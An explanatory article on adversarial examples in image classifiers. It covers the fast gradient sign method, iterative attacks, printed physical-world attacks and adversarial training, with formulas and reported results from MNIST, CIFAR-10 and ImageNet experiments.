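# Adversarial examples and worst-case input perturbations: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and virtual adversarial training

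## What are adversarial examples, and how were they found in deep networks?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, an attacker can change the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image-recognition program that had labelled the photograph correctly will then label it as something unrelated. In 2013, researchers mostly at Google and New York University showed that deep neural networks have this weakness. Some researchers later built attacks, which search for damaging changes. The best-known gradient-based attacks are the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. Others turned to adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs generated afresh as it learns. Virtual adversarial training extends this method to unlabelled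 data.

Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the 2013 paper. He later came to prefer a wider definition, which covers any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as a clean image (*Defense Against the Dark Arts*, 2018). Most of the research concerns the narrower case of a small change to a clean input.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

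A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network does this by computing a probability for every label and returning the most probable one. Its weights, or parameters, θ are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. The loss, J(θ, x, y), measures how badly the network does on an input x whose correct label is y. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

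Training reduces the loss by changing the weights, θ. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights has one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves each weight slightly in the opposite direction. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gradient has one number per pixel, and moving the pixels in its direction increases the loss. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing the weight gradient, can also compute the input gradient with little computation.

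A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attack works without them. Definitions of "black-box" vary. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) let the black-box attacker observe the model's outputs. Goodfellow reserves the term for an attacker with no information about the model and complains that papers use it inconsistently. A full threat model therefore has to state what the attacker knows, as well as what the attacker may change and by how much.

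### Measuring a small change

Researchers often measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Adding 0.1 to all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, while changing one pixel from black (0) to white (1) gives 1 in both norms. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may make, measured in the threat model's norm.

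A value of ε means little without its pixel scale. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 so that the network's inputs run from 0 to 1. An ε of 8 on the 0–255 scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0–1 scale, while an ε of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale is about 77 on the 0–255 scale. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than one storage step, or 1/255 on the 0–1 scale, because the file format cannot store them.

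If ε is small enough that the true class cannot have changed, a researcher can also copy the label from the clean image instead of paying someone to relabel every attacked one. Goodfellow calls the resulting contest a toy game that is useful for basic research but a poor model of real attacks.

Most experiments draw on four collections of images:

- **MNIST** consists of handwritten digits in 28-by-28 greyscale. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, supply 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
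- **CIFAR-10** has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, divides into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The ten classes include airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks.
- **SVHN**, short for Street View House Numbers, comes from Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, lists 73,257 training digits, 26,032 test digits and 531,131 extra ones, all cropped to 32 by 32.
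- **ImageNet** is the hardest of the four, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of the classes, such as the dhole, a wild dog, are obscure enough that people do poorly on them too.

### Evasion before deep learning

People were fooling classifiers years before 2013, mainly to get spam past filters. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, in which each alteration to a message has a cost for the spammer. The spammer's best move is the "minimum cost camouflage", the lowest-cost altered message that the filter accepts as innocent. They tested this on naive Bayes, a simple filter that adds up evidence word by word. The unaltered filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each.

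That spammer knew everything about the filter, which Lowd and Meek (2005) thought unrealistic. In *Adversarial Learning*, they studied an attacker who can only submit messages and see whether the filter blocks them, an early black-box setting. For linear classifiers with yes-or-no features, where all changes count equally, they proved that an attacker can disguise a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a manageable number of queries (polynomial in the size of the problem).

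In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues introduced the use of input gradients in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They ran gradient descent on a classifier's score to make malicious inputs look legitimate, and the method worked on both linear and nonlinear models. In a demonstration on MNIST, they altered an image of a "3" so that a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier before deep learning, classified it as a "7". In a more realistic test on malicious PDF files, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector could train a substitute on 100 files, attack that, and do nearly as well. Small neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their score was almost flat over large regions, which stalled gradient descent. Adding a term that moved the file towards known legitimate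 ones allowed the descent to continue.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, use this history to object to papers that date the field from 2014, when the work on deep networks appeared at a conference. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, still list the 2014 start date as a widespread misconception.

### The smallest perturbation that changes the label

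According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers who discovered adversarial examples in deep networks were trying to interpret what the networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected the background or the object's shape to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible. Goodfellow's earliest written record of the work is a 2012 email from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the paper, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, appeared online at the end of the following year. In 2024 the organisers of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, named it runner-up for their first Test of Time award.

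Szegedy and colleagues posed the search as an optimisation problem. Let f be the classifier, x an image with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and l a wrong label that the attacker has chosen. Then find the perturbation r that solves:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The first condition demands the chosen label, and the second keeps every pixel within its legal range. This is close kin to Dalvi's camouflage problem, with Euclidean length in place of the spammer's costs. It is hard to solve exactly, because the condition on the label gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced that condition with a penalty:

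minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is computed for the wrong label l, so lowering it pushes the network towards that label, while the term c|r| keeps the perturbation small. They solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the function's curvature from the gradients of its recent steps and here keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. An outer line search tried different values of c, checking each time whether the network gave the perturbed image the label l. The paper describes a search for the smallest such c, but in the formula as written a larger c gives a smaller perturbation, so the search should look for the largest c that still succeeds. The procedure would give the exact answer for a convex loss, but neural networks are not convex, so the distances it finds are upper limits on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

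The best-known results concern AlexNet, a deep network for classifying ImageNet photographs. Szegedy and colleagues randomly chose images that AlexNet classified correctly and perturbed them until it labelled every one "ostrich, Struthio camelus". Over 64 examples, the root mean square of the pixel changes averaged 0.0065, which is less than two levels on the 0-to-255 scale. They also made a car detector stop recognising cars. It was built on a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from unlabelled YouTube images. On every network they studied, they found an adversarial example close to each sample they tried.

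### Transfer to other networks

The table below shows the average distortion needed to reduce each model's accuracy on its MNIST training digits to 0%. It also shows how one network, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, performed when Szegedy and colleagues gave it the same distorted digits. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training.

| Model attacked | Its error on clean test digits | Average distortion | Error caused in the 100-100-10 network |
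|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 2% |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.1 | 35.9% |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 48.1% |
| 100-100-10 network | 1.64% | 0.058 | 100% |
| 200-200-10 network | 1.54% | 0.065 | 20.3% |
| Autoencoder with classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 | 9.4% |
| None (Gaussian noise) | – | 0.1 | 0% |
| None (Gaussian noise) | – | 0.3 | 5% |

At a distortion of 0.1, digits altered to fool a linear model caused 35.9% error in a network that was not used to create them, while random noise of the same size caused none. Tripling the noise raised the error only to 5%. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters far more than its size, and different models share some of the damaging directions. This is called attack transferability, and it makes many black-box attacks possible because an attacker can create adversarial examples on a substitute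 model and use them against the real target.

The transfer was uneven, however. The linear models whose examples transferred best also needed the largest distortions, which partly explains their success. At a distortion of 0.062, the error rate was only 2%. Between some pairs of models, there was no transfer at all. The most heavily penalised linear model misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for the 100-100-10 network, about the same as its 21.2% error rate on the clean training digits.

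Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing transfer, but Biggio and Roli point to their own group's experiments, which used substitute classifiers to attack the same kind of model trained on different data.

One possible explanation for adversarial examples was overfitting. A network with many parameters can learn accidental features of its training images, and adversarial examples might exploit them. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained two networks with different architectures on the first half and one network on the second, then made adversarial examples from the test digits.

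At the minimum distortion of about 0.06, adversarial examples made for a network trained on the first half of the data caused 26.2% error in the other network trained on that half, but only 5.9% in the network trained on the second half, where noise of the same size caused 2.4%. When the same perturbations were scaled up to a distortion of 0.1, the errors rose to 98% and 43%, compared with less than 3% for noise.

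The 43% is strong evidence that the perturbations did not exploit only chance features of the first 30,000 images, because such perturbations should have done no more harm than noise to a network trained on none of those images. The drop from 98% to 43% suggests that the training sample still plays some part. Because both halves came from the same pool of digits, the experiment leaves open causes that lie in the digits themselves or in the way such networks learn.

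Szegedy and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the network by calculating, for each layer of AlexNet, an upper bound on how much it can multiply the distance between two inputs. The bound was 2.75 for the first layer and 10 for the second, and multiplying all eight gives roughly 800,000, ignoring the normalisation steps between layers. With bounds this large, a tiny change to the input could cause a big change in the output, but the bounds don't prove that it does. Small bounds would have ruled this out, so Szegedy and colleagues proposed penalising large ones during training.

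### The first adversarial training

Adversarial examples may expose what a network has failed to learn, so Szegedy and colleagues tried training on them, using MNIST and another 100-100-10 network. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and continually replaced part of the pool with new examples made against the current network. Test error fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training.

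The improvement over dropout amounts to about ten digits in a test set of 10,000. It appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer, with a separate pool of adversarial examples for each, and the higher layers seemed to benefit most. They measured clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs classified correctly, but gave no figure for how well the retrained network resisted new attacks.

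The experiment was small because adversarial examples took so much computation to generate. Each one needed its own run of L-BFGS, repeated for different values of c, and became outdated as the network's weights changed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy later described the procedure as impractical at the time, and said the computation required was part of the reason nobody had shown the procedure to beat dropout on a leading benchmark.

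It was still unclear how a network could do so well on test images and fail on near-copies of them. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples might occupy "pockets" of the input space that are extremely improbable, so that a test set almost never contains one, yet dense, so that one lies close to virtually every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which have zero total length on the number line even though some lie arbitrarily close to any point. The guess fits the failure of random noise to find adversarial examples, but it doesn't explain why two separately trained networks should have their pockets in the same places. Szegedy and colleagues also acknowledged that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur. Within a year, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had proposed a different cause, that networks behave too much like linear functions.

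## How can one gradient step fool a network?

A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker shifts every input slightly in the direction of its weight's sign, the small increases in the score add up to a large one over thousands of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around any given image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) therefore uses a single gradient instead of a slow search with L-BFGS.

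### How small changes add up

Let w be the list of weights, x the list of n inputs and w·x the score. Adding a perturbation η changes the score to:

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Under an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker can choose each element of η separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. The score rises most when η = ε sign(w), which sets each element to +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. The score then rises by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If there are n inputs and the average absolute weight is m, the rise is εmn. For a given m, the rise therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

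With 1,000 inputs, weights of +0.05 or −0.05, and ε = 0.1, the attack shifts the score by 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a shift from −2.5 to 2.5 raises the probability of the positive class from 8% to 92%.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If each input moves up or down by 0.1 at random, each one contributes +0.005 or −0.005 to the score, and most of these contributions cancel. The standard deviation of the total is 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16. The attack's shift is about 32 times as large (a factor of √1,000).

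The theorem in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives the same √n gap for linear classifiers when perturbations are measured in the L2 norm. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi extended it to other norms in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018). For L∞, the gap is proportional to ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is √1,000 in the example above and about 0.8√n for weights that point in a random direction. If only one weight is nonzero, the ratio is 1 and the gap disappears. A large number of inputs therefore widens this gap only when the classifier spreads its weight over many of them.

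Growth in proportion to n also assumes that the average weight stays the same size as inputs are added. If the weights shrink so that ‖w‖₂ stays fixed, the attack's effect grows only as √n and the effect of noise doesn't grow, so the ratio between them still grows as √n.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network's loss is not a linear function of the pixels, but over a small enough region a linear function approximates it:

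J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker can change only the last term, which has the same form as w·η, with the gradient in place of the weights. The solution therefore has the same form too:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

To carry out the attack, a program runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label and backpropagates once to get the gradient. It keeps only the sign of each element of the gradient and moves the corresponding pixel by ε in that direction. It can then clip any pixel that has left the legal range. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes a software library that includes this clipping as an option.

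The sign function comes from the choice of norm. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, describe FGSM as taking the allowed step that correlates best with the gradient. Under an L2 budget, that step would follow the gradient itself, so pixels with larger gradients would change more.

Unlike the L-BFGS attack, FGSM fixes the size of the perturbation in advance and accepts any wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation. The paper gives a version that targets a chosen label by subtracting ε times the sign of the gradient of that label's loss from the input.

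Goodfellow and colleagues expected one step to work because engineers build networks from nearly linear parts. They choose these parts because they are easier to train. A rectified linear unit, for example, passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. The table shows how FGSM performed against several models, including networks of maxout units.

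| Model | Images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

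The values of ε are not comparable across datasets. On MNIST, a change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white and is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this value by arguing that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits. They rescaled the CIFAR-10 images to give the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

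In their best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look identical. This ε corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image file after GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the change was made to the 32-bit numbers fed to the network and was too small to alter the 8-bit image. The example therefore shows how sensitive the network is, but an attacker limited to ordinary image files could not have used that exact perturbation.

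### The linear explanation

The success of such a crude attack was part of the argument for linearity. If the loss curved sharply near each image, the gradient at the image would be a poor guide to the loss a distance ε away.

Goodfellow and colleagues took an image of a 4, moved it steadily along the FGSM direction and plotted a maxout network's score for each digit. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of ε. This contradicts the earlier guess that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, although the plot covers only one image. If they instead fill broad regions, a perturbation only has to point in roughly the right direction, which makes it less surprising that a perturbation made for one network also fools others.

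Different networks also often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because the networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. To test this, they made adversarial examples on a maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier, which is linear up to its final conversion to probabilities, and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near particular points. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of transfer, but not all of it.

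Under direct attack, the RBF network still misclassified more than half of the digits, but its confidence when wrong averaged 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean test digits. The network generalises poorly, though, and attempts to build deeper models with enough curvature to resist attack ended in high training error. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a tension between making networks easy to train and making them hard to fool.

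Two other rows of the table are evidence against rival explanations. Averaging twelve networks still left an error of 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole group, and 87.9% when it used only one member's. If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging should have removed most of these errors. A generative model failed on 97.5% of the attacked digits, even though such models learn what the images themselves look like and so might be expected to recognise an altered one as unnatural.

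These results make near-linearity a plausible cause, but they do not establish it as the main one, and later researchers have disputed it. A simple linear model is useful here because we can work out every step of the attack exactly.

### Logistic regression and weight decay

Logistic regression gives the label y = 1 a probability of σ(w·x + b), where b is a constant, and the other label is y = −1. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. The loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), so it always falls as the margin rises. Since the margin is exactly linear in x, the FGSM perturbation, −εy sign(w), is the most damaging one in the whole budget. It reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁, and training against it means minimising the average of:

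ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues printed multiplies the ε‖w‖₁ term by y, which would reward large weights on examples labelled −1. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) pointed out the error, and *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) uses the correct form. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proved a version that covers other norms. With an L2 budget, for instance, the margin falls by ε‖w‖₂.

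In the original experiment, FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a logistic regression model classifying 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

The formula resembles L1 weight decay, which minimises ζ(−y(w·x + b)) + λ‖w‖₁. But weight decay adds its penalty to the loss, whereas adversarial training subtracts its penalty from the margin, inside ζ. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ is 5. The attack raises the loss from 0.13 to 3.05 for an example with a margin of 2, but only from 0.00005 to 0.007 for one with a margin of 10. The adversarial penalty has almost no effect on the loss when the margin is large enough, while weight decay adds the same amount at any margin.

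Goodfellow and colleagues therefore considered L1 weight decay the more pessimistic method. It is even more pessimistic with several classes, because it penalises the weights of every class as if one perturbation could exploit them all. In their maxout networks, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network learn but did not improve it.

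Galloway and colleagues dispute that the penalty fades by itself. When they trained logistic regression on the 3s and 7s with ε = 0.25, the model spent much of its training with margins so low that ζ was almost a straight line, where the adversarial penalty acts just like L1 weight decay. A proof by Feng and Paudice helps explain the disagreement. They showed that if a linear boundary classifies every training example correctly even after the worst attack, gradient descent eventually drives the adversarial loss towards zero, so the penalty can fade as Goodfellow and colleagues described. The 3s and 7s probably do not meet this condition at ε = 0.25, since the model that Galloway and colleagues trained on FGSM examples still misclassified about 29% of attacked test digits.

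Weight decay also worked better in their experiments than the original comparison suggested. With clean error at about 4%, an L1 penalty reduced the error under FGSM from 99% to 43%, and an L2 penalty reduced it to 59%. A much stronger L1 penalty reduced it to 25%, below the 29% of adversarial training, but they warned that a single such score is weak evidence of robustness in general. An attacker could reduce the adversarially trained model's accuracy to chance by turning a few pixels white. The model with the L2 penalty withstood both attacks reasonably well. They saw the improvement from weight decay as evidence against the linear explanation, because the models became much harder to fool while remaining linear.

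In linear regression, where the output is a number, L∞ adversarial training can give almost the same results as the Lasso, which is regression with an L1 penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the two on data from 442 diabetes patients and found nearly indistinguishable coefficients. But when there are more parameters than examples, adversarial training fits the training data exactly for every perturbation budget below a threshold, while the Lasso does so only as its penalty approaches zero.

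### Training on FGSM examples

A linear model cannot keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different labels. A network with a hidden layer can, if it is large enough, but ordinary training gives it no reason to. Goodfellow and colleagues supplied one by mixing the clean loss with the loss on an attacked copy:

J̃(θ, x, y) = αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

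They set α to 0.5, which weighted the two losses equally, and did not try other values. At each training step, the program attacks the current batch of images using the current weights, computes both losses and updates the weights to reduce their average. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, call this the first adversarial training method, but Szegedy and colleagues had already tried a much slower version with L-BFGS.

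The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed because the sign function is flat except at its jump, so its derivative can't show how the attack changes with the weights. Smoother attacks, such as adding a scaled copy of the gradient, would let training account for that change, but they improved clean accuracy less.

On MNIST, adversarial training reduced the clean test error of a maxout network with dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes in 10,000 digits. The network still made errors on attacked training images, so Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged it from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on attacked validation images to decide when to stop training. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%; adversarial training lowered this to an average of 0.782% over five runs. This was the best published result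 for models given no information about how the pixels are arranged, though it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

The effect on attacked digits was much larger. Error under FGSM at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network was still 81.4% confident on average when it was wrong.

Training with random noise gave no comparable protection. Networks trained with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still had 86.2% error under FGSM, and those trained with noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε had 90.4%. As in the linear example, random changes mostly cancel, so they rarely move the network's score as far as an attack would.

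The 17.9% is a weak measure of robustness because FGSM was used for both training and testing. In the paper's transfer experiment, adversarial examples made on the original, undefended network caused 19.6% error in the adversarially trained one, more than examples made with the trained network's own gradients. An attacker with full access could also have used these examples, so the error under the worst allowed perturbations must be at least 19.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues did not try an attack that takes several steps within the same budget. Such attacks can defeat this kind of training completely. *SORA* (2026) describes networks whose accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to 0% within a few passes through the training data, while their accuracy under FGSM rises.

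## Why did training on one-step attacks fail against repeated steps?

An attacker can take repeated small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, whereas FGSM uses one gradient for the whole distance ε. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio developed attacks of this kind and trained ImageNet networks on one-step attacks. These networks resisted one-step attacks very well, but attacks with repeated steps still fooled them.

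### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced the basic iterative method, which starts at the clean image X₀ = X and repeats a small FGSM step:

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip(Xₙ + α sign(∇ₓJ(Xₙ, y)))

After each step, the clipping function returns every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the legal range of 0 to 255. The step size α was 1, so each step changed a pixel by one level. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 20 for ε = 16 and 10 for ε = 8. A pixel needs 16 steps in one direction to change by 16, so 20 steps leave four to spare. The program recomputes the gradient at each step, so a pixel's value can also reverse direction and end less than ε from where it started, whereas FGSM changes almost every pixel by the full ε.

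ImageNet has many similar classes, and an attack that accepts any wrong label may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. The iterative least-likely-class method aims for a more serious mistake. It targets y_LL, the label to which the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image:

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip(Xₙ − α sign(∇ₓJ(Xₙ, y_LL)))

The minus sign lowers the loss for the target label. A one-step version makes a single move of size ε. Neither version needs the correct label, which mattered in training.

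Kurakin and colleagues tested the attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. FGSM halved its top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the most probable label is correct) even at the smallest budgets, but raising ε to 32 made little further difference. The iterative attacks did more damage with finer perturbations. A companion paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), reports error rates for one Inception v3 network at ε = 16 of 65% under FGSM, 78% under the basic iterative method and 100%, after rounding, under the iterative least-likely-class method. A single gradient is evidently a poor guide over 16 pixel levels, even if the network is nearly linear over shorter distances.

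### Printed and photographed attacks

Earlier attacks on neural networks fed altered pixels directly to the classifier. To test whether the perturbations would still work after passing through a camera, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and attacked images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a handheld Nexus 5X phone, roughly straight on and under normal indoor lighting. QR codes in the corners of each page let a program correct the perspective and crop each image from the photo. Inception v3 then classified the cropped images.

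They measured the damage to the attack with the destruction rate:

destruction rate = (images classified correctly when clean, wrongly when attacked, and correctly again after printing and photographing) / (images classified correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked)

Each experiment began with 102 images. The researchers chose the images in the last column of the table because the digital attack had already succeeded on them and the network was at least 80% confident in its wrong answer.

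| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 16, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The iterative least-likely-class method was the strongest attack on digital images but the weakest after the images were printed and photographed. At ε = 16, it reduced accuracy to 1% on the digital files, but the network classified 60% of the photographs correctly. With FGSM, accuracy was about 36% both before and after printing.

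Kurakin and colleagues concluded that iterative attacks rely on subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which printing and photography disturb. When they selected only the attacks that had fooled the network most confidently, the iterative perturbations were more fragile, which supports this explanation, although FGSM's were less fragile. In a separate test with simulated distortions, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the iterative examples.

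Other researchers doubted that such attacks would work outside a controlled setting. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reports that the perturbations on printed stop signs mostly stopped working as the camera's distance changed. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that signs built to fool a classifier did not fool two standard object detectors, which must locate the sign as well as name it.

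Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered part of this doubt by including the distortions in the attack. Their method, expectation over transformation, draws random rotations, lighting changes and other transformations t, and looks for an altered input x′ that maximises:

average over t of [log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ × distance(t(x′), t(x))]

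The first term rewards an input that fools the classifier from many viewpoints, and the second keeps the visible change small. In 100 photographs of a 3D-printed turtle with a pattern made this way, taken from varied viewpoints, an ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation.

Very small perturbations can survive printing too. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the 2016 test but included the printer and camera in the attack. At each step they printed and photographed the current images, computed the loss from the photograph, and calculated the gradient as if printing had not changed the images. With ε = 4 and 12 steps, the network classified none of six images correctly, compared with three under an ordinary iterative attack.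 The sample is very small, but the result suggests that iterative perturbations failed when printed in 2016 because the attack had ignored the printer and camera.

Commercial systems have been harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models against published attacks that hide road signs. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attack has to succeed at every moment the system might detect it.

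The choice of norm can also matter more for printed images than for digital ones. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned 144,000 attacked ballot marks. L2 and L∞ attacks were the most effective digitally, but L1 or L2 attacks were the most effective after printing, depending on the model.

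### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Earlier adversarial training had used small datasets such as MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues applied it to Inception v3 on ImageNet, using 50 machines that each processed 32 images at a time. In each batch of 32, they replaced 16 images with attacked versions made against the current weights. The loss was:

(sum of clean losses + λ × sum of attacked losses) / (16 + 16λ)

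They set λ to 0.3, which gave the attacked half of each batch about 23% of the weight. Mixing clean and attacked images was important because the network used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs using statistics from the whole batch. They also drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for every attacked image, since a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value.

The training attack was the one-step least-likely-class method. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's validation images.

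| Test attack | Network | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely class | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One-step least-likely class | Adversarially trained | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative least-likely class | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative least-likely class | Adversarially trained | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
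| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | Adversarially trained | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Training on one-step attacks raised accuracy under the one-step attack at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to the accuracy on clean images. Under the iterative version of the same attack, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%. Against the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

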